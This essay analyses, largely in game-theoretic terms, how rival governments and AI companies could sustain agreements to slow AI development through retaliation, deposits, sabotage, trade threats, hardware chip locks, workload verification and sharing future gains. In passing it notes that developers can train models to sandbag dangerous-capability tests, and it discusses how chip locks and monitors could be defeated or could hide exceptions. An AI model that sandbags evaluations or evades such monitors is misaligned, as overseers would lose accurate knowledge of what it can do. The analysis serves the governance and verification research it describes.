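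The calculation also assumes that a defector loses its lead as soon as its rival responds, and that each then has an even chance of winning. That may be roughly true of ordinary research. But if AI is already speeding up its own development, a rival that starts ten months late may never catch up and would need some other way to stop the defector.

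## Can retaliation before anyone wins deter defection?

Two sides that expect to deal with each other again can punish cheating without any deposit, by refusing to cooperate next time. Whether this works depends on three payoffs from the Prisoners' Dilemma. *T*, the temptation, is what a side gets by defecting while the other cooperates. *R*, the reward, is what each gets if both cooperate, and *P*, the punishment, is what each gets if both defect.

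Suppose each side cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects itself. This strategy is a "grim trigger". A side that keeps cooperating gets *R* in every round. A defector gets *T* once and *P* in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good when:

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

Here δ is how much a side values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

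If *T* is 5, *R* is 3 and *P* is 1, δ must be at least 0.5 for cooperation to hold. A government that values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's has a δ of 0.95, well above that threshold. Cooperating forever is worth 60 to it, and defecting is worth 24 (5 now, plus later payoffs worth 19). With the same δ, it would keep cooperating for any *T* up to 41.

A round lasts as long as the other side takes to notice a breach and respond. If the payoffs are yearly rates and the response takes a month instead of a year, the government would resist a temptation of about 470 a year, because it would gain from defecting for only a month.

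### When winning ends the game

Some opponents of a pause in AI development object that this reasoning fails when one side can win outright. If a country uses a nuclear weapon, its enemy knows within minutes and can retaliate. But a country could gain a decisive lead in AI secretly, through a project that looked like ordinary research until it succeeded. If the lead then kept growing by itself, the other side would discover the breach too late to respond.

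A lower δ in the formula can account for the chance that the game ends. If there is a 50% chance each year that somebody wins and later payoffs stop mattering, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.475, which is too low to deter even a temptation of 5. If both sides knew which round would be the last, they would defect in every round. Neither could punish the other after the last round, so both would defect in it. Neither would then lose anything later by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

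But whether the game ends depends largely on whether anyone cheats. If everybody keeps an agreement not to build dominant AI, nobody wins and the game continues, unless an outsider wins or permitted research leads to an unexpected breakthrough. A defector needs time to end the game, and the other side can respond until the defector wins. So retaliation can work if detection and response together take less time than the defector needs to get from breach to victory.

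Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret project, and the other side then needs two months to stop it. If the defector needs a year to win, the inspectors have ten months to notice the project and an 11% chance of missing it. If AI speeds up research so that the defector needs only six months, the chance of missing it rises to 41%. If the defector needs two years, the chance is below 1%.

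The parties can lengthen the final stretch by agreeing to stop development earlier. Stopping two years short of a decisive advantage gives inspectors much more time than stopping six months short. But that margin may shrink as the parties continue permitted research and install more chips, as they do in Gan's model.

Retaliation must also leave the defector worse off than the agreement would. Under a grim trigger, the other side resumes its own project, which returns the defector to an open race. An even chance of a prize of 1,000 is worth 500 before allowing for the danger of the race. That could easily be more than the agreement is worth, in which case retaliation would not punish the defector.

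Now suppose the response permanently ends the defector's project. The agreement is still worth 60, and a defector that fails is left with 20 (a payoff of 1 a year). The table shows how small the defector's chance of winning before the response must be to deter it, and how large a deposit would deter it if that chance were 10%. The defector is assumed to forfeit the deposit only if it fails.

| Prize | Highest chance of winning that still deters | Deposit needed if the chance is 10% |
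|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | None |
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 64 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 1,064 |

With a prize of 1,000, the deposit would have to be worth slightly more than the agreement. If a faster response cut the defector's chance of winning from 10% to 5%, a deposit of about 9.5 would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, but escrow seems much more practical as a supplement to fast retaliation than as a replacement for it.

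### Racing, pacing and hidden models

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without a government forcing them to.

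In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If the leading firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's, but both firms earn more if they advance together.

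Suppose developing at full speed makes a firm's profits grow at 20% a year and its rival's shrink at 10%. The safety threshold advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above it. If both firms develop at full speed, their profits grow at 10% a year. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at 5% a year and there is no risk of disaster.

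If the risk is below 5% a year, the extra growth from racing outweighs it, and the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If the risk is between 5% and 10%, they may end up racing or pacing. Both would rather pace, but a firm that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up 10 percentage points of growth, which is more than the risk it avoids. Above 10%, a firm that is ahead would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival kept racing, so pacing is stable but an endless race no longer is.

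In general, the two cutoffs are:

Pacing becomes possible: (1 − *g*) × (α − β)

Endless racing stops being stable: (1 − *g*) × α

Here α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold advanced at 80% of full speed, they would be 2% and 4%.

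In the middle range, the firms can use a grim trigger, in which both keep pace with safety until either stops doing so, and then both race forever. But if development is already far ahead of safety, the leader will keep racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Because companies hold back some of their strongest models, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm can see what its rival has developed. A firm can then race unnoticed during the delay and keep the lead it has built even after its rival responds. Pacing fails whatever the delay when the risk is low, can survive any delay when the risk is high enough, and in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

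The longest delay that still sustains pacing depends on the competition. With a risk of 7% a year and a discount rate of 15%, the firms in the example could sustain pacing with a delay of up to 4.7 years. If racing instead raised a firm's profits at a rate of 200% a year and lowered its rival's at 195%, almost all of the firm's gain would come at its rival's expense, and the longest delay would be about four months.

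Even that may be optimistic for a winner-take-all race. The firms in the model earn profits for as long as there is no disaster, and neither can win outright, so a firm that discovers cheating can always respond and the cheat always has future profits to lose. If there were a final prize, a delay as long as the final stretch would rule out retaliation. However, the firms also ignore any harm a disaster does to the rest of society, and a government that cared about this harm would be more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

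Slow information can also prevent restraint, because firms can't promptly see when a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level, because a firm that stops at that level knows its rival will see this and stop too. If each learns of the other's stopping too slowly, neither can count on a prompt response, and both may race until disaster strikes.

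But better information does not always help. When firms only moderately trust their rivals to be rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is even faster.

### Sabotage

A government could also try to stop a rival's project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might use covert operations, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on the facilities. Each state knows this, so it has less reason to make such a bid.

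The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Sabotage would come before anyone had won, so it does not depend on the loser still being able to hit back. A larger prize also makes the threat more believable, because a rival that expects to lose everything has a stronger reason to act. A deposit stays the same size however much the prize grows.

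Only a few governments could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence based on this threat can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI development and can sabotage it. A state that lacked either ability could not deter others but would still face their threats.

A government could carry out sabotage quickly once it decided to, but knowing when to act is harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because new algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that cost much less than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and several laboratories may share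 the work.

False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose agencies examine 1,000 large AI projects over the years, of which 20 are secret bids for dominance. If they flag 90% of those bids but also 5% of the harmless projects, they raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% of alarms are correct. The adversary in the earlier example, which would attack whenever the danger exceeded 20%, would act on every alarm, including the 49 false ones.

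*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that states lack clear red lines they could monitor. It also questions whether sabotage would stop a rival's progress. If an attack delayed a project by only a few months, the defector might accept the delay and protect its next project better.

Sabotage could also do enormous harm to the attacker, because it invites retaliation and might lead to war. States that expect sabotage from each other may also want to strike first. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, so it attacks first. A similar fear drives declining states to war in Fearon's and Powell's work.

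Sabotage is one of the few threats that could in principle stop a state on the verge of winning, but it may be hardest to carry out at that point. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour deterrence over racing, but they warn that advanced AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. That would leave only the threat of missile attacks, which they consider dangerously unstable. Sabotage would therefore be most likely to succeed early on, when the evidence that a project is dangerous is weakest.

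Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend deterrence by sabotage because they think states are unlikely to stand by while a rival gains an insurmountable lead. They argue that governments will probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that measures such as better communication between rivals and placing data centres where an attack would not kill civilians could make deterrence more stable. That seems a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would deter reliably.

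### Throttling trade

Restricting trade is a milder threat. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expect China to reject any agreement to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a mutual deal.

In the repeated game, trade restrictions lower *P*, the payoff when cooperation fails. Suppose a deal that keeps China in second place gives it 1.5 a round, compared with 1 in an open race and 5 for cheating. China would keep the deal only if δ were at least 0.875. If trade restrictions reduced its payoff in an open race to −1, a δ of 0.58 would be enough. A better deal that gave China 3 a round would help even more, because a δ of 0.5 would then be enough without any restrictions.

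Any government with an important trading partner can make this kind of threat without building anything first. It can announce restrictions within days, but the damage may take months to build up as stocks run down and contracts expire. A country that expects restrictions can stockpile what it needs or find other suppliers.

Restrictions also hurt the country that imposes them, and the other side can respond with its own. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, notes that China answered American tariffs in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. A president facing angry manufacturers might be tempted to lift the restrictions before they had worked. Having them take effect automatically after a confirmed breach would delay this temptation but not remove it.

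A threat to restrict trade works only if the target still has something to lose. On 16 November 2026, three days before a summit with China, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). If Washington withholds these chips however China behaves, it cannot use them as a reward for restraint. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a related choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly.

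The threat to withhold chips may also be weakening. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If so, restrictions could still slow a Chinese project that needed more chips, but they would slow it less as the gap closed.

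Trade restrictions would probably do little against a country about to win. If they cost a defector 2% of its income a year and it needed six more months, it would lose about 1% of a year's income before winning, and afterwards it might be able to force its rivals to reopen trade. A chip embargo would not stop it either if it already had enough chips to finish. The same restrictions would matter much more to a country that was five years from winning and had to double its stock of chips to get there. They therefore seem most useful for securing an agreement and for punishing breaches detected early.

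### Where US–China talks stand

The United States and China have not agreed to slow AI development. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they said they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, Wu reports. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

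On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined a US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two countries would compare methods for testing advanced models before release and alert each other directly to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down.

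Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding covers military use of AI, so a country could keep to it and still race to build the most powerful system.

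An alert channel could make false alarms less dangerous by letting a government ask about a suspicious project before attacking it. But a government that was cheating would have no reason to answer honestly. To detect a secret project in time, the two countries would need inspections or some other way to check on each other, and the measures announced so far do not include any.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argued that slowing AI would require mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust. It warned that important groups might not take the idea seriously until at least one of the American and Chinese governments treated it as a priority or a real possibility. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

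## Do chip locks escape the problem by blocking defection?

A large enough prize outweighs any deposit, but a perfect chip lock would block defection however large the prize was. Real locks might fail, and they restrain only the chips that have them.

### How the lock would work

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, the device behind Aarne and Petrie's model of a stable agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the manufacturer seal an AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could read, encrypt and digitally sign it. If sensors detected tampering, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The designers could also make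 it disable the AI chip permanently.

The signatures let a data centre's owner prove facts about its work without revealing the details. Each device records its part of a computation, and the guarantee processors combine the records. The owner could then show that it trained a model with fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, without disclosing the exact number or anything else about the model.

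The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It could block any training run above a certain number of operations unless the model passed safety checks, or require several governments to approve each large run.

Because AI changes quickly, the rules would have to change too. Each version of the rules and the software that applies them would expire after a set time, perhaps three months, and the chip would stop working if its owner hadn't installed a newer version by then. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists a reliable clock among the processor's requirements. The first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.

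Few governments would trust a lock that their rival had designed. Aarne and Petrie would publish the whole design and station international inspectors in the factories. If that were not enough, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor, and every device could contain both and lock whenever their outputs differed. They suggest this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, which seems cheap for a lock that both blocs could rely on.

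### Who approves new rules

In the basic version of the scheme, a small group of "approvers", probably major powers, must all sign each update. The guarantee processor checks their signatures using public keys that the manufacturer stores in it during assembly. Any approver can veto a new rule, which protects it from rules aimed at its own industry. But the approver least worried about AI then decides how strict the rules can be. Governments could instead require a large majority of votes, although Aarne and Petrie expect each major power to demand enough votes to block changes by itself.

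Expiry dates could also let one approver extract concessions, because every chip stops if the approvers cannot agree on an update in time. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version. With only three approvers, two could still refuse an extension to put pressure on the third. Chips could also fall back on basic rules that allowed small computations, but this would be hard to build into early devices.

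This arrangement could help with the problem Fearon and Powell identified, that a rising state cannot promise to keep offering good terms once it is strong. If it needed its rivals' signatures to change the rules on its chips, the promise would depend less on what it wanted later. A state that can make its own chips could still leave by making new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually, which would give other states time to react.

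A lock can enforce a promise only if the hardware can detect a breach. As Petrie and colleagues point out, a chip cannot detect whether an owner searching for software flaws means to repair or exploit them. Locks are therefore better at enforcing a promise not to build dominant AI than a promise not to misuse it.

### Checking or blocking

Governments could also use this hardware without restricting what the chips can run. Owners would have to prove that they had kept the agreement, and other governments would retaliate if the proof was missing.

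Under such a verification-only agreement, the other side can respond to a breach at once, because nothing restricts its own chips. That keeps the defector's head start short. But both sides also keep large stocks of chips that they could switch to forbidden work overnight. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang" and warn that if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could be extremely fast and dangerous. (That danger is also a reason not to break the agreement.)

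On-chip rules prevent ordinary breaches, since nobody can start a forbidden project simply by deciding to. But if one state did defeat the lock, its rivals' chips would still be restricted. Removing those restrictions could take a while, so the defector would get a longer head start than it would without the locks.

Aarne and Petrie's stability inequality illustrates the difference. In the earlier example, fast verification held a defector's chance of winning to 55%, and the agreement was stable as long as winning was worth no more than 2.02 times as much. If a state had already defeated the lock and so had a 90% chance of winning, the limit would be 1.23. They conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable. They would favour on-chip rules if a breach lasting only hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025.

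However, a state deciding whether to attack the lock doesn't know whether it will succeed. Its choice depends on what happens if it fails, which their model leaves out. To extend the model with illustrative figures, suppose a government values the agreement at 1 and winning at 10. Defeating the lock would be worth 8.1 to it on average, after allowing for a 10% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance of losing the race anyway. If a failed attempt did the government no harm and left the agreement in place, it would gain by trying, however small its chance of success.

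So even a very good lock needs a penalty for trying to break it. The penalty can be far smaller than the prize because the government will probably fail to break the lock. The table shows how large a deposit would deter the attempt if inspectors noticed every failure and the government then forfeited the deposit.

| Chance of defeating the lock | Deposit needed if winning is worth 10 | Deposit needed if winning is worth 100 |
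|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 4.2 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 20 |

When winning is worth 10, a lock that failed 5% of the time would cut the required deposit from at least 3.5 times the agreement's value to about a third of that value. If inspectors noticed only half the failed attempts, the deposit would have to double.

The prize still matters, because deterring a government that valued winning at 100 would take a lock that almost never failed. Such a government would also be willing to spend more on defeating the lock. A lock therefore makes the problem much smaller but doesn't remove it, and it works best together with a deposit.

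### Catching compromised chips

Both kinds of agreement depend on hardware that works as claimed, so Aarne and Petrie propose several layers of inspection during manufacture. Cameras and staff from each bloc would watch the factories. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and each device would go to a randomly chosen testing site and a randomly chosen customer. Inspectors would also pick perhaps one finished device in 1,000 for much more thorough tests.

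If a batch contains 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that inspectors pick at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63%

The 63% figure assumes that the tests never miss a compromised device. The same sampling rate would catch a batch of 100 about 10% of the time and a batch of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. Testing three devices in every 1,000 would raise the 63% to 95%. Sampling alone therefore detects large batches well but small ones poorly, though a cheat would also have to get past the other inspections.

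After the chips left the factory, an international body would record who owned each one, and inspectors would visit data centres at random to check that the chips were still there and showed no signs of tampering. Aarne and Petrie also expect intelligence agencies to search for secret data centres and for AI researchers whose behaviour suddenly changed. If a government reported that some chips had gone missing, other governments might want a way to switch them off, such as an operating licence that each chip must renew regularly.

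### Chips outside the system

Companies already own huge numbers of AI chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on the chip makers' records, after which owners would return some of the chips to have locks fitted. A census could find most of the chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centres. But it could hardly prove that no government had a secret data centre, since governments can influence the companies that keep the records.

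Gaming graphics cards are another gap, because the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, because they doubt that enough of these cards exist for a large secret project, and a government or company that bought a big share of them would be easy to notice.

New chips made outside the system could become the larger problem over time. To prevent this, governments would have to register chip factories and some of the machines used in them. When Aarne and Petrie were writing, no country had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, which made secret production harder. This obstacle may weaken as China's chip industry grows.

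The parties would also need to agree on which chips count as AI chips. The United States revised its definition for export controls in October 2023. Aarne and Petrie judge that the new definition covered the right chips, because buyers who had found legal ways around the old one turned to smuggling. This suggests that the parties could agree on a workable definition but might struggle to keep track of the chips.

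Chips without locks would matter less as they aged and companies installed newer ones. But better software would make each old chip more useful.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale and estimated a faster rate, about sixfold a year. After two years, training an equally capable model would take a ninth as much computing at the first rate and a thirty-sixth at the second.

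Any fixed limit on training therefore goes out of date quickly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that blocked only training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would not have stopped them. Public estimates of the computing behind Claude had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't judge it reliably without some form of verification.

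Better algorithms also make small numbers of uncontrolled chips more dangerous. Suppose a government has 1,000 chips outside the system, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. They would take almost eight years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, the same chips could get the same result in about 80 days. At the slower rate, they would need a little under eleven months.

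Training one such model would not bring dominance, however, because rivals with far more chips could still run far more copies of theirs. Aarne and Petrie respond similarly to the objection about algorithms. They argue that the same discoveries help whoever has the most computing power to train still better models, so the best-equipped developers should stay ahead and can use their AI to defend against everyone else's. They think it is enough to control the most advanced AI at any given time, without holding back some fixed level of AI forever.

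That reply works for an agreement under which the leading models keep improving at a controlled pace. It is much weaker for a halt, because the leading models stop improving while a secret project catches up and eventually passes them. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and bringing more chips under control. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar problem with rules that can only become looser, since training runs small enough to be allowed at first might later become dangerous.

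If an agreement's chip locks limited large experiments, algorithms might also improve more slowly, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms but still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. However, AI is already doing a growing share of that research, which could speed it up even with the same number of chips.

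Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement that would restrict dangerous AI research directly, as well as limit the scale of AI training. Restricting the research would address the cause of the problem, but small experiments and work on paper leave far fewer traces than a data centre does.

Another possibility is to limit what a model can do, regardless of how little computing went into it. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The companies would not cross a limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which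 models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable.

Petrie and colleagues think a guarantee processor could, in principle, also stop a training run once the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. But developers can train a model to deliberately do badly on the test, and preventing that is a very difficult unsolved problem.

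### What exists today

The complete lock is still a proposal. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they thought very secure hardware and sophisticated ways of checking claims could take several years to develop. Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which encrypt data and can prove how a device is set up. Early versions of the lock could build on these features and rely on locks, seals and cameras for physical security.

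Work on verification has moved faster. The TIME article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support such work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system records network traffic and repeats some of the computations to check that the operator described them truthfully. Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

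Inspectors might also learn a good deal from outside the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current that a chip drew while idle, training a model, or doing inference (running an already trained model). Kimpson then used only the readings from permitted work (idling and inference) to build a monitor that flagged any that looked different. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

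The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, inspectors watching 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could look for that pattern instead of investigating each alarm. The method also depends on a recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss forbidden training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

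Mathematical proofs could cover a different part of the problem by showing that a data centre is running an approved model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a research system meant to let a company commit to a particular model and then prove that each answer came from it. Such proofs would not reveal other chips that the company had failed to declare.

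Engineers disagree about what to verify first. An agreement could stop all training and allow only inference from approved models, which is probably easier to check. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the effort into this approach. An agreement that only limits training is harder to check, but governments might accept it more readily than a complete stop.

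An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, is fairly optimistic even under pessimistic assumptions. It finds that inspectors could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and that rules for AI in data centres could become verifiable within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from several countries that the Safe AI Forum published in November, is more cautious. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and notes that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and need more research and testing. The pilots support the cautious view, because testing one rack or one chip is very different from verifying a network of data centres whose owners may be trying to cheat.

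David (in Somerville), a LessWrong writer who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that if governments wanted to pause training now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, making a pause much less expensive. But nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, does not expect governments to stop racing just because verification is possible. They would still have to decide that the prize was not worth the danger.

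## Can the prize be made smaller instead?

If no deposit can outweigh the prize, the parties could try to shrink the prize by promising each side a large share of whatever advanced AI makes possible. Each side would then have less to gain by winning.

### Half of everything, or a gamble on all of it

Forethought's essay on deals between great powers gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. If they race, the winner ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000.

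The deal's appeal depends on how much a government values more resources when it already has a lot. Forethought assumes that every tenfold increase is worth the same to it, which economists call logarithmic utility. Then 1 unit is worth 0, 10 units are worth 1, 100 are worth 2 and 10,000 are worth 4. A race at even odds is worth the average of 4 and 0, which is 2, the same as having 100 units for certain, and the deal offers fifty times as many units.

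More generally, racing is worth 4*p* to a side whose chance of winning is *p*. It prefers an even split as long as:

4*p* < log<sub>10</sub>(5,000) ≈ 3.7

This stops being true when *p* passes about 92%, so both sides accept an even split unless one of them is very confident of winning. Above that point, the split has to favour the leader. A side with a 99% chance of winning would insist on at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units.

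An agreement that froze both sides at 10 units would be far less likely to hold. The table extends Forethought's example to compare the two agreements, leaving out the risk of catastrophe. In this example, forfeiting the deposit takes away nine-tenths of what a failed defector has left, but only a very small share of what a successful one has.

| Agreement | Chance of winning above which a side defects |
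|---|---|
| Both stay at 10 units | 25% |
| Both stay at 10 units, with a deposit | 40% |
| Each gets 5,000 units | 92% |
| Each gets 5,000 units, with a deposit | 94% |

On these figures two equal rivals would both abandon a freeze, with or without the deposit, and both keep an even split.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about utility. If a government valued resources by their square root, so that each extra unit still mattered less than the last, it would reject an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70%. If it valued them in proportion to their amount, it would reject the split at anything above 50%. Sharing therefore does much more to restrain easily satisfied governments than ambitious ones, which deposits also fail to restrain.

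A deal also works better early. Forethought measures the benefit of a deal by what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept. At even odds, 9,800 units remain. When one side has a 90% chance of winning, 6,016 remain, and at 99% only 879. If the sides are level but expect news that will give one of them a 90% chance, both do better by agreeing beforehand, because there will be less to gain from a deal afterwards, whichever side the news favours. A side that is already ahead may be tempted to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share to settle now.

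### Once one side is ahead

The odds may be even when the sides sign a deal, but they can change afterward. A side that becomes certain of winning can gain another 5,000 units by breaking the deal. A deposit would have to be worth 5,000 units to cancel that gain, but each side owns only 10 when it signs.

A winner with 5,000 of the 10,000 units might not want the rest very badly. On the logarithmic scale, going from 10 units to 5,000 adds 2.7, while going from 5,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.3. Fairly modest reasons, such as its own laws or the trouble of fighting, might then be enough for the winner to keep its word. But a rival with 5,000 units could be dangerous, and a government might seize those units out of fear even if it had no use for them.

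Forethought discusses several ways to hold the deal together. In the first, the two sides grow in step and each retaliates if the other gets ahead of schedule. This resembles Schelling's advice to split a large bargain into instalments. The arrangement works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent. It restricted defences against nuclear weapons so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable, and a deal on AI might similarly leave each side able to disable the other's systems.

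The instalments become harder to police as growth speeds up. Suppose both economies are supposed to double every year, one secretly grows twice as fast, and the other takes a month to notice. The cheat is then about 6% ahead, which is probably not decisive. If the economies are supposed to double every month, the same delay leaves the cheat twice as rich. Forethought also concedes that a country might secretly amass the technologies it needs to break away, while keeping its visible growth on schedule until it does.

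The parties could also agree on less at a time. A first deal might cover only resources that they could use within 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again towards the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. A limited deal is easier to sign, but whoever is stronger at the next round can demand better terms. Both sides know this, so they may start racing for the stronger position well before the first deal expires.

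To enforce the agreement, each party could also delegate some of its decisions to AI systems that would respond proportionately to any breach, even when human leaders would rather let it pass. This would be a more flexible version of the Soviet Dead Hand. According to Forethought, the difficulty is checking the other side's system. Inspectors would have to rule out a hidden exception, and the country with the better AI would probably also be better at hiding one.

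The most ambitious option is for the United States and China to build a joint military force, run by AI systems bound to the treaty and strong enough to punish either country. This has no successful precedent in human history, because a force that can overpower every government is itself the greatest prize. Forethought hopes that AI systems that both countries helped design could resist tampering and be easy to verify. The force would also have to stay stronger than whichever country was ahead, so both would have to keep supplying it with their best technology.

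Short of that, the two could make it hard for either to manage alone by merging some functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. It worries that leaders may find the most promising mechanisms too strange to trust.

### Pledging part of the winnings

The first proposals for sharing the gains from AI applied to companies. Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) turned it into a detailed proposal. Long before any of them was likely to win, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them.

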